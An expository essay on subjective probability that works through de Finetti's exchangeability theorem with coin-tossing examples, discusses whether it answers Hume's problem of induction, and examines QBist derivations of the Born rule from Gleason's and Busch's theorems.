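Cards are a more familiar example of symmetry without extendibility. Someone who draws a red card from a shuffled deck should lower their probability of red for the next card from 26/52 to 25/51. This cannot happen in a mixture of i.i.d. assignments, where the probability of two heads exceeds the square of the probability of one head by the variance of q. The variance cannot be negative, so a head never makes the next head less probable. Someone whose assignment is exchangeable therefore cannot expect later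 tosses to compensate for earlier ones. Any real series of tosses is finite, but Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that a short part of a long symmetric series is close to a mixture.

### Learning without a bias

Suppose Ana, the agent with the bent coin, has no idea how it will behave. The textbook choice is a uniform prior, with P(q) = 1 for every q. Jacobs and Staton (2020) point out in *De Finetti's Construction as a Categorical Limit* that she can state the same opinion without mentioning q, by saying that in any number k of tosses, every number of heads from 0 to k has probability 1/(k + 1). For seven tosses, five heads has probability 1/8, and so does every other number of heads.

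This is enough to work out what Ana learns. Suppose the first ten tosses give seven heads. She gave probability 1/11 to seven heads in ten, and there are 120 orders in which they could occur, so the sequence she saw had probability 1/1,320. If another head follows, there will be eight heads in eleven tosses. Ana gave that number probability 1/12, and it has 165 possible orders, so the longer sequence had probability 1/1,980. Her price for a bet on heads at the eleventh toss, called off unless the first ten go as they did, is the ratio of the two:

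(1/1,980) / (1/1,320) = 1,320/1,980 = 8/12.

She started with a probability of 1/2 and has moved most of the way to the observed frequency of 7/10 without ever estimating an unknown probability.

The same calculation with q uses Bayes's rule. The data multiply the weight at each q by the probability that q gives them, and we then rescale so that the total is 1 again:

P(q | data) = P(q) q⁷(1 − q)³ / p(data).

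The average of q under the new weights is again 8/12. Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century that, with a uniform prior, the average after n heads in N tosses is (n + 1)/(N + 2).

A second agent, Ben, has handled many coins and expects this one to be nearly fair despite the bend. His prior is Beta(10,10), so P(q) is proportional to q⁹(1 − q)⁹. It peaks at 1/2 and is the distribution Ana would have after seeing nine heads and nine tails. Ben's price for the next toss is (n + 10)/(N + 20), so after seven heads in ten it is 17/30, or about 0.567. Before the first toss, Ana and Ben would both pay fifty cents for a one-dollar ticket on heads, so that bet alone doesn't distinguish them. But a one-dollar ticket on heads in both of the first two tosses is worth 33 cents to Ana and 26 cents to Ben.

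A third agent, Clara, is certain that no coin can be very biased. She spreads her weight evenly over values of q between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives nothing to the rest. Here are the three agents' probabilities for heads on the next toss:

| Agent | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, uniform prior | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Ben, Beta(10,10) prior | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.696 |
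| Clara, only 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.598 |

After a thousand tosses, Ana's and Ben's prices for a one-dollar ticket differ by less than half a cent. Clara's probability of heads is almost 0.6, and if 70 per cent of the tosses continue to land heads, it will keep approaching 0.6 but never exceed it.

### Why Ana and Ben agree and Clara does not

Ben's price is a weighted average of his starting value, 1/2, and the observed frequency. The starting value has weight 20/(N + 20), which is two thirds after ten tosses and about two per cent after a thousand. Ana's starting value has weight 2/(N + 2), so the data outweigh it sooner.

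Bayes's rule explains this in terms of q. Seven heads in ten tosses are only about 1.24 times as probable with q = 0.7 as with q = 0.6. For 700 heads in a thousand, the ratio is the hundredth power of the unrounded figure, about 2.4 billion. Unless the prior favoured 0.6 by a comparable factor, almost all the weight will now be near 0.7. But a weight of zero multiplied by 2.4 billion is still zero, which is why Clara stays where she is, though she is coherent throughout. An agent with an i.i.d. assignment is a more extreme case, with all the weight at one value.

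According to Weiss, the theorem is really about how different gamblers come to agree through repeated experiments, provided that none of them starts with probabilities of zero in the wrong places. Agreement may take a long time. An agent with a Beta(1,000,000, 1,000,000) prior rules out no value between 0 and 1, but after 700 heads in a thousand tosses still gives the next head a probability of 0.5001. This agent will eventually agree with Ana, but only after millions of tosses. For any fixed number of tosses, some agent whose prior excludes no value will still disagree with her.

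Convergence also requires the agents to adopt their conditional prices once they see the results. Before tossing, Ana prices heads at 8/12 on a bet that goes ahead only if the ten tosses turn out as they did. As with the football bet and the rain, coherence at that time does not force her to name 8/12 after the tosses. Weiss accepts this but derives a weaker constraint, which Bas van Fraassen called the reflection principle. Suppose Ana is sure in advance that after one head she will price the next at 0.60. Her called-off bet on that next head now costs 2/3, or about 67 cents per dollar. If the first toss lands heads, she expects to sell for 60 cents what she bought for 67, and if it doesn't, she gets a refund. So her present prices should agree with the prices she plans to have later, but this does not rule out a change of mind that she had not foreseen.

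### How frequency enters

P(q) is the agent's degree of belief about the limiting frequency of heads, so a subjectivist can use it even though it looks like a probability of a probability. In the urn proof, before the limit, the weight at the fraction m/M is the agent's probability of getting m heads in M tosses. People can bet on that ordinary event and settle the bet by counting heads. As M grows, these beliefs approach P(q).

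The probability of heads on a single toss is the average of q under these weights, ∫ qP(q) dq, which is the frequency the agent expects. A version of this holds even without exchangeability. The number of statements in a list that an agent expects to be true must equal the sum of the probabilities the agent gives them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey calls this de Finetti's law of small numbers in *Probabilism and Induction*. If Ana gives each of ten tosses probability 1/2, she must expect five heads, whatever she thinks about how the tosses are connected. The law follows from the addition rule, and so from the bookmaker argument.

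Ana's degree of belief that a single toss will land heads therefore has a definite relation to frequency, but neither defines the other. Subjectivists can explain why people look at frequencies when they set probabilities, at least for agents whose beliefs are exchangeable, contrary to what a frequentist might claim.

The connection is weaker than a frequentist would like, though. Ana is certain that her price would approach the actual frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses. But Clara is just as certain of this about her own price, because she is certain that the frequency will lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If it turns out to be 0.7, she is wrong, and her certainty was never evidence about the coin. The theorem guarantees that agents with exchangeable beliefs expect their prices to approach the frequency, but not that the prices will do so.

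The theorem also does not show that the bias is unreal. Someone who believes in chances can take q to be the coin's chance of landing heads and P(q) to be uncertainty about that chance, and every formula stays the same. What de Finetti removed was an argument for chances, namely that statistical practice makes no sense unless there is an unknown chance to estimate. Weiss stresses the "as if" for this reason. (Critics suspect that an "as if" bias which does everything a chance does is a chance by another name.)

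### When the order matters

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses, starting with heads. Ana's price for heads on the next toss is 51/102 = 1/2, even though most people watching would expect heads. Her assignment depends only on the number of heads and tails, not their order, and she has seen fifty of each. Further alternation will not make her take the pattern into account, because she committed herself to treating order as irrelevant when she judged the tosses exchangeable before the first one.

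Most people would not hold such an assignment. Suppose Ana gives 99 per cent of her belief to the exchangeable assignment and one per cent to a machine that produces strict alternation, beginning with heads. Under the uniform prior, an alternating sequence of twenty tosses that begins with heads has a probability of about one in 3.9 million. After seeing that sequence, Ana favours the machine by about 39,000 to one and is almost certain of heads on the next toss. Because she reserved that one per cent, she can learn the pattern, but her overall assignment is not exchangeable and de Finetti's formula does not apply to it.

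The theorem has generalizations for agents who take some account of order. In one of them, the agent considers two sequences equally probable if they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of step, from heads to heads, heads to tails and so on. This is a form of *partial exchangeability*, and it lets the agent learn that heads usually follows tails, though not every pattern. The agent must still judge which generalization to use, just as they must judge whether to treat a given series of trials as exchangeable, which the theorem doesn't determine.

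### Does this solve Hume's problem?

David Hume asked what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Some philosophers, including Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms, think de Finetti's work contains an answer. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction* (2022), argues that it does not, using the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black.

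With Ana's prior, the probability that the next raven is black is 101/102, or about 0.99. But as Schwarz points out, an agent may start by giving equal probability to every possible sequence of black and white, which seems at least as impartial. This is the i.i.d. assignment with q = 1/2, so it is also exchangeable, and after a hundred black ravens the next one is still as likely to be white as black. Another agent may start out strongly expecting a hundred black ravens followed by a white one, and after the first hundred will confidently predict white. Both agents are coherent and update by Bayes's rule.

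The agent who expects a white raven can't be faulted simply for lacking exchangeable beliefs, because their beliefs may be exchangeable under another description of the birds. Schwarz shows this with an example modelled on Nelson Goodman's "grue". Call a raven *blight* if it is one of the first hundred and black, or a later one and white. Call it *whack* if it is one of the first hundred and white, or a later one and black. Suppose an agent has Ana's prior, but over sequences of blight and whack. The hundred black ravens are all blight, so this agent gives probability 101/102 to the next raven being blight, which means white. Ana and this agent make the same symmetry judgement about different descriptions, and coherence gives no reason to prefer either one.

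According to Schwarz, Skyrms answers that agents whose beliefs have some such symmetry will always expect some past frequencies to continue, whether of blackness or of blightness. Schwarz grants this and adds that symmetric beliefs are also practical, because nobody could store a separate probability for every sequence of a thousand ravens. But he thinks someone who looks at all the evidence and concludes that the sun will explode before tomorrow is irrational, even if they are coherent, and that a solution to Hume's problem has to explain why. He calls the subjectivist's refusal to explain this a "capitulation" to inductive scepticism. In reply to a comment on his post, he allows that Solomonoff induction, which favours sequences that short computer programs can generate, might be a candidate for a real solution, though he is not fully convinced.

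Jeffrey tries to base his defence on an assumption weaker than exchangeability. He imagines a possibly loaded die that shows 21 aces in a hundred tosses, where he knows the total but not which tosses were aces. If he gives all 101 tosses the same probability of an ace, the addition rule alone implies that the first hundred probabilities add up to 21, so each is 0.21, and so is that of the next toss. This makes the substantial assumption that the probabilities are still equal after he learns the total. An agent with a uniform prior over the frequency of aces would give each of the first hundred tosses 0.21 and the next one 22/102, or about 0.216. Jeffrey recognises that the equality might not survive. He notes that if you use one person's weight to estimate that of someone who looks similar, a surprising reading on the scale may make you doubt the similarity rather than revise your estimate.

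Jeffrey also considers the complaint that this begs the question by using the agent's initial opinion where it should use evidence. He replies that a subjectivist need not accept the contrast between opinion and "information", because a scale reading enters the calculation only as a further opinion, held with full confidence. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that reading a scale justifies confidence in a way that merely feeling confident does not.

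De Finetti answered in his 1937 paper that experience never corrects an opinion. Before the first toss, Ana already had a price for a bet on heads at the eleventh toss if the first ten contained seven heads. When she sees seven heads in ten tosses, she uses that price. She has no reason to regard her original 1/2 as a mistake, since it was her price without that condition. She also hasn't moved closer to a true probability, because for de Finetti there isn't one. People who see the same hundred ravens make similar predictions because they began with similar opinions about which differences matter.

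This explains how Ana's expectations follow from her earlier beliefs, which is part of what Hume asked about. It does not explain why she should have had those beliefs, and it restates that part of his problem as a question about symmetry. Schwarz is right that coherence cannot supply this explanation, but those who believe in chances have no less to explain. As he notes, they have to assume that each raven's colour is an independent chance event. They also have to assume that the constant chance belongs to being black and not to being blight, although a hundred black ravens fit a constant chance of either equally well.

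## One measurement on one quantum system

Ana learned about her coin by tossing it many times. Suppose she now has a single spin-1/2 particle, which she will send through a magnet once. She has not decided where to point the magnet, so for each direction she names a price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the result is "up". The bookmaker cancels the bets on any direction she doesn't choose.

Coherence requires her prices for "up" and "down" along the same direction to add up to a dollar, but it does not connect the prices for different directions. She could name 80 cents for "up along x", 80 cents for "up along z", and 10 cents for "up" along the direction midway between them. A bookmaker who trades tickets with her on all three will have to cancel at least two of the bets, and she might win the one that remains. (Measuring the particle three times in a row would not help the bookmaker,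 because each measurement changes what she expects from the next.)

A physicist would tell Ana that 10 cents is wrong, because under the Born rule her first two prices fix the third at about 92 cents. Since only one of the three measurements can be performed, the connection between the prices must come from something besides the betting argument.

### Gleason's theorem

Caves and colleagues derive the connection from three premises about a system of dimension D. The dimension is two for a spin-1/2 particle, which a magnet can send in two directions, and three for a spin-1 particle, which it can send in three. The first premise is that every set of D one-dimensional projectors at right angles to one another corresponds to the possible outcomes of some measurement, exactly one of which will occur. The second is that the agent's prices for these outcomes are coherent, so they sum to one. The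 third is that the prices are *noncontextual*, meaning that the price of an outcome depends only on its own projector and not on the others in the set.

If D is at least three, there must then be a density operator ρ such that

p(Π) = tr(ρΠ)

for every one-dimensional projector Π. This is Gleason's theorem, which the American mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. An agent who satisfies the premises therefore has a quantum state and follows the Born rule, even if they have never heard of either.

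The three outcomes of a measurement can be represented by perpendicular axes e₁, e₂ and e₃. A second measurement keeps e₁ but rotates the other two axes by 45 degrees in their plane. If Ana gives e₁ a probability of 0.5 in the first measurement, the premises require her to give it 0.5 in the second as well. The probabilities of the two rotated axes must then add up to 0.5, as must those of every other perpendicular pair in that plane. The same reasoning applies to every other axis: its probability and those of any perpendicular pair in the plane at right angles to it must add up to 1. Because measurements share outcomes in this way, each probability is connected to all the others. Gleason showed that only density operators give probabilities that satisfy all these conditions, but his proof is long and difficult.

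Gleason required the numbers for each measurement to sum to one. Caves and his co-authors justify this requirement with the bookmaker argument, and they think Gleason's theorem can be regarded as "the greatest triumph of Bayesian reasoning". Bayesians have always looked for ways to turn information into probabilities, and here the structure of the measurements alone restricts every agent to probabilities given by a density operator, though it does not determine which one.

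The theorem also implies that, in three or more dimensions, an agent who accepts its premises cannot be certain of every measurement result, as a roulette player with perfect data could be. The reason is that no density operator gives only zeros and ones for all measurements. *Gleason-Type Derivations of the Quantum Probability Rule for Generalized Measurements* (Caves, Fuchs and colleagues, 2003) notes that this fact immediately implies the Kochen–Specker theorem, by which one cannot label every projector true or false so that each measurement has exactly one true outcome.

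### The exception in two dimensions

Gleason's theorem does not cover the spin-1/2 particle. In two dimensions each projector belongs to only one measurement, because the partner of "up along **n**" is always "down along **n**". The third premise therefore cannot relate the probabilities in one measurement to those in another.

For example, Ana could give "up" the probability ½(1 + cos³θ), where θ is the angle between the magnet and the z axis. Reversing the magnet's direction changes the sign of the cosine, so her probabilities for "up" and "down" always sum to one. Like an agent with the pure state "up along z", she gives "up" probability 1 at 0 degrees and ½ at 90. At 60 degrees, however, she gives it 0.5625, while the Born rule gives 0.75 for that state. She satisfies all three premises, but no density operator gives her probabilities. Another agent might be certain of "up" for every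 direction in the northern hemisphere and of "down" for every direction in the southern.

*Quantum states and generalized observables* (Busch, 2003) extends the theorem to every dimension, including two, by also considering generalized measurements. The price of a bet on an outcome must again depend only on the operator for that outcome.

Two procedures show what goes wrong with the cubed cosine. In the first, Ana tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn the magnet 60 degrees to one side of z or 60 degrees to the other, and her ticket pays if the result is "up". In the second, she points the magnet along z and then draws a card from a full deck. After "up" the ticket pays unless the card is a spade, and after "down" it pays only if the card is a spade. The operators for "the ticket pays" are

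½Π₊ + ½Π₋ and ¾Π_up + ¼Π_down,

where Π₊ and Π₋ belong to the two tilted directions. Both equal ½(I + ½σ₃), so they are the same operator. But Ana's cubed cosine gives the first ticket a price of 0.5625 and the second 0.75. The agent with the two hemispheres would pay a full dollar for the first ticket and 75 cents for the second. Under the Born rule with the state "up along z", both cost 75 cents.

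Busch's general proof takes about a page. Suppose one measurement has outcomes E₁, E₂ and E₃, and another combines the first two into E₁ + E₂. Since E₃ has the same price in both and the prices in each measurement sum to one, the price of E₁ + E₂ must be the sum of the prices of E₁ and E₂. If we divide an operator into n equal parts, each part therefore has one nth of the price, so multiplying an operator by a fraction multiplies its price by the same fraction. A larger operator never has a lower price, so the same rule holds for irrational multiples, which lie between fractions. The price is thus a linear function of the operator, and by linear algebra every such function has the form tr(ρE). Because prices are never negative and sum to one, ρ is a density operator.

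The proof is so short because it assumes more. According to *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026), Busch's additivity is much stronger than Gleason's. Gleason's premise equates an outcome of one sharp measurement with an outcome of another. Busch's also equates the ticket with both the coin and the card, which come from visibly different procedures. Ana can refuse to price them equally without exposing herself to a sure loss, because she can carry out only one of the procedures on her particle. So for spin-1/2, the Born rule depends even more heavily on noncontextuality.

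Caves and colleagues proved in 2003 that one kind of generalized measurement, the *trine*, is enough to derive the Born rule for spin-1/2, provided that prices vary continuously with direction. In a trine, three arrows lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and each outcome has the operator ⅓(I + **n**·**σ**), where **n** is its arrow. Each arrow belongs to many trines, because we can rotate the plane around it, so these measurements do share outcomes. If Ana used her cubed cosine for a trine with one arrow along z, she would price the three outcomes at 2/3, 7/24 and 7/24. Those prices add up to 1.25, so a bookmaker could sell her all three tickets and be sure of a profit from a single measurement.

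### Three prices that fix a fourth

If Ana accepts the premises, including the one for generalized measurements, we can work out how far her beliefs about some magnet settings determine her beliefs about the others. Fuchs and Stacey describe an agent who considers measuring a spin-1/2 particle along x, y or z and then thinks about a fourth direction. If we count "up" as +1 and "down" as −1, an agent who gives "up" probability p expects an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is the component of the state's arrow along the magnet.

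Let Ana's probabilities for "up" along x, y and z be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Her expectations are then 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so her arrow is **S** = (0.6, 0, 0.6). The direction midway between x and z is **m** = (1, 0, 1)/√2, and her expectation along it has to be

**S**·**m** = (0.6 + 0.6)/√2 ≈ 0.85.

Her probability for "up along **m**" is therefore (1 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.92. Her first three expectations fix this probability and the probability for every other direction. The density operator, here ρ = (0.8, 0.3; 0.3, 0.2), is only a step in calculating the fourth expectation from those three.

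Now suppose she gives "up" a probability of 0.9 along both x and z, and still 0.5 along y. The expectations along x, y and z are then 0.8, 0 and 0.8. The same calculation gives an expectation of 1.6/√2 ≈ 1.13 along the fourth direction, which would mean a probability of about 1.07. If she followed the rule, she would pay about $1.07 for a ticket that pays at most $1.

Each of Ana's three opinions is allowed on its own. Ordinary coherence requires only that every expectation lie between −1 and 1, so the permitted triples fill a cube. Quantum theory also requires that the squares of the three expectations add up to at most 1, which restricts the triples to the ball of radius 1 inside that cube. The squares of Ana's expectations add up to 0.72 in the first example and 1.28 in the second.

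She therefore has to revise something, but the theory doesn't determine what. She could lower both expectations to 0.7, or keep 0.8 along x and lower the one along z to 0.6. Fuchs and Stacey imagine an agent whose lab table is a little crooked and who has more experience with the odd fourth direction than with the other three. That agent might keep her opinion about the fourth direction and adjust the others to fit. They compare this with Savage's remark that a person can use the probability rules to find an inconsistency but has to choose how to remove it.

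### What entitles a Bayesian to noncontextuality?

A bookmaker can guarantee Ana a loss if she sets a price of $1.07, but she arrives at that price only by using the Born rule. If she rejects the rule and prices the fourth direction at 50 cents, nobody can guarantee her a loss. Similarly, in three dimensions, she can give e₁ a probability of 0.5 when the alternatives are e₂ and e₃, and 0.4 when they are the turned pair, and still be coherent as long as her prices for each measurement sum to one. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (2000), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, describe noncontextuality as the "only further ingredient required" for Gleason's theorem, but all the connections between different measurements depend on it.

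Ichikawa (2021), in *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics*, derives the Born rule from the betting argument while requiring coherence only for bets on commuting projectors, which one experiment can settle together. Ichikawa concludes that the probabilistic side of quantum mechanics is as subjective as probability theory itself. But Ichikawa writes the agent's price from the start as q(P), a function of the projector P alone. This assumes noncontextuality without argument, because it gives P the same price in every measurement.

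Once we grant the premise, Ichikawa's method also covers bets on a second measurement that the bookmaker calls off unless a first one has a certain outcome Q. If P can occur only when Q does, the usual rule for called-off bets gives the price q(P)/q(Q). In three or more dimensions, only one assignment of prices to all projectors agrees with this, and its density operator is

ρ_Q = QρQ / tr(ρQ).

Physicists call this the Lüders rule for updating a state after a measurement. Suppose Ana's state is the pure state made of equal parts of e₁, e₂ and e₃, and a first measurement shows only that the outcome is not e₃. Her new state has equal parts of e₁ and e₂. Her price for the outcome midway between e₁ and e₃ is now 1/4; without the first measurement, it would have been 2/3.

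Caves and colleagues acknowledge in their 2003 paper that noncontextuality is an assumption, and they give what they call a minimal argument for it. One could describe each measuring device separately, with its own list of outcomes, but the quantum formalism assigns the same operator to outcomes of different devices. Someone who used the formalism to describe the measurements but gave those outcomes different probabilities would be ignoring part of its structure.

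How convincing this argument is depends on how physicists assign operators to outcomes. They give two outcomes the same operator when they expect the outcomes to be equally probable however the system was prepared. This makes noncontextuality close to a definition, because someone who thinks the probabilities differ should not have used the same operator. The substantial claim is then the first premise, that projectors can label the outcomes of all measurements in this way. This premise could have been false, and physicists came to believe it because of experiments.

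### From a law of thought to a norm

In their 2001 paper, Caves and colleagues answered the objection that a physical law, the Born rule, prescribes quantum probabilities. They argued that the Born rule is fundamental as a rule of inference, "a law of thought", which follows from coherence for anyone whose probabilities fit the structure of quantum questions. They also wrote that the laws of nature restrict degrees of belief. The two statements are compatible if nature determines which measurements exist and which outcomes they share, and the probability rule then follows by reasoning.

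Calling the Born rule a "law of thought" is still generous, because it applies only to people who accept what quantum theory says about measurements, and someone could reject that without making a mistake in reasoning. The addition rule, by contrast, applies to someone betting on football in any possible world, including one where physics is purely Newtonian.

Fuchs and Stacey now treat the Born rule as a norm, a relation that agents should strive for among their own probabilities, and no longer ground it in logic. They say that an agent who violates it is not inconsistent in a purely logical sense. In their view, the conflict is between the agent's wish to do well in the world and the character of the world.

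This is a more accurate account of what the theorem provides, but it gives agents less reason to follow the Born rule than the addition rule. Before kick-off, we can show the agent who misprices a football match that a loss is guaranteed, but we can't show Ana a guaranteed loss on her 10-cent ticket. We can only tell her that people who used the Born rule have done well in many experiments, and this evidence consists largely of frequencies. A subjectivist can use it without circularity, just as Ana used the seven heads in ten tosses. But it will persuade only agents whose earlier beliefs allow them to learn from it, and Clara showed that coherent agents need not have such beliefs.

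The mathematics does not favour a subjective reading. Busch proves the theorem and then interprets the probabilities as propensities, or tendencies of the system. If a pure state gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, he takes the corresponding property to be objectively indeterminate. On this view, a particle in a two-path device is present in each path to a certain degree. The theorem's premises do not exclude such tendencies, although Caves and his co-authors can reply that the premises contain no reference to them.

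### The Born rule without operators

If the Born rule is a norm for an agent's probabilities, we should be able to write it using only probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey do this with a reference measurement, whose outcome probabilities determine the whole state. For a spin-1/2 particle, the tetrahedron measurement can serve as the reference measurement.

Consider two experiments. In one, Ana first makes the tetrahedron measurement, which leaves the particle in the pure state that points to the corner she found, and then sends it through the magnet. In the other she goes straight to the magnet. Let P(Rᵢ) be her price for corner i, and P(E|Rᵢ) her price for the magnet result E after corner i. For the first experiment, the ordinary *law of total probability* gives

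P(E) = Σ P(Rᵢ) P(E|Rᵢ).

For the second, the Born rule becomes

Q(E) = Σ [3P(Rᵢ) − ½] P(E|Rᵢ).

We can check this with Ana's expectations of 0.6, 0 and 0.6, taking E to be the outcome "up" along the direction midway between x and z. The corners of the tetrahedron are the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), each divided by √3.

| Corner | P(Rᵢ) | P(E given Rᵢ) | 3P(Rᵢ) − ½ |
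|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.423 | 0.908 | 0.770 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.077 | 0.092 | −0.270 |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding the products gives 0.64, her probability for "up" if she makes the tetrahedron measurement first. Using the last column instead of the second gives 0.92, the same as before.

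The factor of 3 arises because the tetrahedron measurement disturbs the particle. On average, it leaves the particle with an arrow one third as long as the original. To get the probability for the undisturbed particle, we triple the distance of each P(Rᵢ) from 1/4, its value when Ana knows nothing. This gives 3(P − ¼) + ¼ = 3P − ½. The expression depends on the device. Weiss points out that if the device left the particle pointing away from the corner instead of towards it, the expression would be 1 − 3P.

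One of the weights in the table is negative, but this does not violate probability theory, because the weights are not prices. The ordinary law applies only if one of the four corners actually occurs, and in the second experiment none of them does. Without quantum theory, Ana's prices for the two experiments would be unrelated, so Fuchs and Stacey regard the new rule as an addition to probability theory rather than a correction.

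As with the magnet directions, some sets of prices are not allowed. Each corner's probability can be at most 1/2, and the squares of the four probabilities can add up to at most 1/3. The squares of Ana's probabilities in the table add up to 0.31. The more confident expectations of 0.8, 0 and 0.8 give four probabilities that sum to one and are all below 1/2, but their squares add up to about 0.36, which is over the limit.

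In dimension D, the factor is (D + 1)P(Rᵢ) − 1/D, and the reference measurement needs D² outcomes with the same kind of symmetry as the tetrahedron. By late 2025, researchers knew of such measurements for every dimension from 2 to 196 and for some higher ones up to 45,372. Most people in the field expect them to exist in every finite dimension. If they do not, less symmetrical reference measurements still give a more complicated rule of the same kind.

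### How much of the rule is quantum?

Weiss shows that at least the form of this rule for combining the probabilities is not unique to quantum theory, although Fuchs and Stacey call the rule "uniquely quantum". The thesis covers generalized probabilistic theories, a large family that includes classical probability, quantum theory and many theories that nobody thinks describe our world. For example, the states of the simplest system might form a square instead of a ball.

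Weiss begins with an agent who has a reference measurement. Two preparations that lead to the same prices for its outcomes must lead to the same prices for the outcomes of every other measurement. Likewise, two outcomes that have the same price after each reference result must have the same price after any preparation, which is noncontextuality in another form. The price of E when the reference measurement is not made is then some function of the P(Rᵢ) and the P(E|Rᵢ). If Ana is unsure which of two preparations took place, her price for E should be the weighted average of her prices for the two cases. The function must therefore preserve these averages, and Weiss proves from this that it is linear in the P(Rᵢ).

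In any theory of the family that allows every mathematically possible state and outcome, one can then choose the states that follow the reference results so that each weight becomes

αP(Rᵢ) + (1 − α)P₀(Rᵢ),

where P₀ is the assignment of an agent who is completely uncertain and α is a constant. For the tetrahedron, α = 3 and P₀ = 1/4, which gives 3P − ½. With α = 1 we get back the ordinary law of total probability.

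A coin can also follow such a rule. Suppose a coin lies in a closed box with a device that reads which side is up and then turns the coin over one time in four. Ana believes to degree 0.9 that the coin shows heads. If she uses the device first and then opens the box, her probability of seeing heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. To recover the 0.9 for opening the box directly, she can replace the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 with the weights 2P − ½, which are 1.3 and −0.3, since 1.3 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.9. One weight is negative and α is 2, even though the coin always shows either heads or tails.

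The modified law by itself therefore does not show that a system is quantum. For the coin, Ana can replace the clumsy device with one that reads the side without disturbing it, and α returns to 1. Weiss proves that a theory with a non-disturbing reference measurement is equivalent to a classical theory, so no such measurement can exist for the spin-1/2 particle.

This partly supports the subjectivists. The linear form of the Born rule follows from fairly general demands on how an agent's beliefs fit together, and it would hold in many worlds unlike ours. But for the same reason, it cannot explain why Ana should use quantum theory instead of one of its rivals. Quantum theory differs from them in which sets of prices it permits, and for spin-1/2 these form a ball. Weiss also derives the quantum set of states, for finite dimensions, from conditions on a single reference measurement, but counts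 the motivation for some of the assumptions among the open questions. A subjectivist's best answer to why Ana's three expectations have to fit inside the ball, when coherence allows the whole cube, still relies on what physicists have learned from experiments.

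## A prediction made with certainty

Someone who is certain of the result of a football match must price a bet that pays $1 on that result at $1, but this determines very little about how they should price other bets. With a quantum system, certainty about the result of one measurement also determines the prices of bets on measurements whose results the agent cannot predict. In 2001, Caves and colleagues used this to answer the objection that quantum states would be arbitrary if they were degrees of belief, but in 2007 they withdrew an important part of that answer.

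### From one certainty to a whole state

Suppose Ana is certain that her spin-1/2 particle will give "up" if she points the magnet along z. Coherence requires her to price that result at a dollar. If she also accepts the premises of Gleason's theorem, in the version for generalized measurements, her prices come from a density operator with some arrow **S**. The Born rule then gives

½(1 + S₃) = 1,

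so S₃ = 1. The arrow cannot be longer than 1, so its other two components are zero. Ana's state is therefore the pure state "up along z", and no other state fits her certainty. The same is true in every dimension: if tr(ρΠ) = 1 for a one-dimensional projector Π, then ρ = Π.

This state determines the rest of her prices. She has to give "up" a probability of 3/4 when the magnet is 60 degrees from z, and 1/2 at 90 degrees, even if she had no opinion about those settings before. These probabilities follow from her certainty about z, but they also depend heavily on noncontextuality, as the cubed cosine showed.

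According to Caves and colleagues, an agent in Ana's position who assigns any other state accepts a sure loss. Suppose she is certain of "up along z" but assigns a pure state that leans 60 degrees away from it. She will then sell the bookmaker a $75 ticket that pays $100 if the result is "up", although she is certain she will have to pay. But unlike in the football example, the bookmaker profits only if the result is "up". If it is "down", Ana keeps his $75. Her loss is therefore sure only if "down" is impossible. Ana believes it is, but it is less clear whether anything besides her belief rules it out.

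### Why maximal information is not complete

The 2001 paper describes an agent like Ana as having *maximal information*. A roulette player with maximal information would be certain of the answer to every question, but Gleason's theorem rules this out for a quantum system. Caves and colleagues write that in quantum mechanics, "maximal information is not complete and cannot be completed". In three dimensions, an agent who is certain of the outcome e₁ can predict the result of the infinitely many measurements that include e₁, but can't be certain about any other measurement. For example, the outcome along the axis midway between e₁ and e₂ has probability 1/2.

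The slogan is meant to explain how a physical law can prescribe probabilities that are still an agent's degrees of belief. Ana has maximal information but must still assign a probability of 3/4. On this account, classical and quantum probabilities are the same kind of thing and differ only in the information behind them.

Caves and his co-authors add that nobody can verify Ana's state by measuring her particle. No measurement can distinguish with certainty between "up along z" and a pure state tilted 60 degrees from it, so anyone who wants to know which state she assigned must ask her or read her notes. They count this as a further reason to regard states as knowledge, but it is a fairly weak one, since nature may contain facts that no single measurement can reveal.

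Stacey (2019), in *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*, points out that the slogan also fits a system that is not quantum. In a toy theory devised by the physicist Robert Spekkens, a system is always in one of four hidden states, numbered 1 to 4, and an observer can never learn more than half of the information needed to identify the state. An observer who knows that the state is 1 or 2 can predict with certainty whether a test will find the system in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, but gives probability 1/2 to each result of a test that separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}, or {1, 4} from {2, 3}. Similarly, an agent who is certain of a spin along z gives probability 1/2 to each result of a measurement along x or y. But in the toy theory there is more to know about the system, namely which of the four states it is in.

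### A fact about Ana or about the particle?

Ana's certainty could be just a state of mind. In that case, the 2001 argument requires only that anyone certain of "up along z" assign the corresponding pure state. It gives no rule for when to be certain. If Ben is certain of "up along x" for the same particle, for whatever reason, he meets the same requirement equally well by assigning the pure state for that outcome.

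Alternatively, something about the particle or the laboratory could justify Ana's certainty. Everyone who knew this fact would then have to assign the same state, which would answer the complaint about arbitrariness. But the fact would then determine the state, and it is hard to see why the state would be less objective than the fact. The 2001 paper needs the second reading to get a unique state from information, but it needs the first to keep all probabilities subjective. The word "information" obscures this difficulty because information is normally about something.

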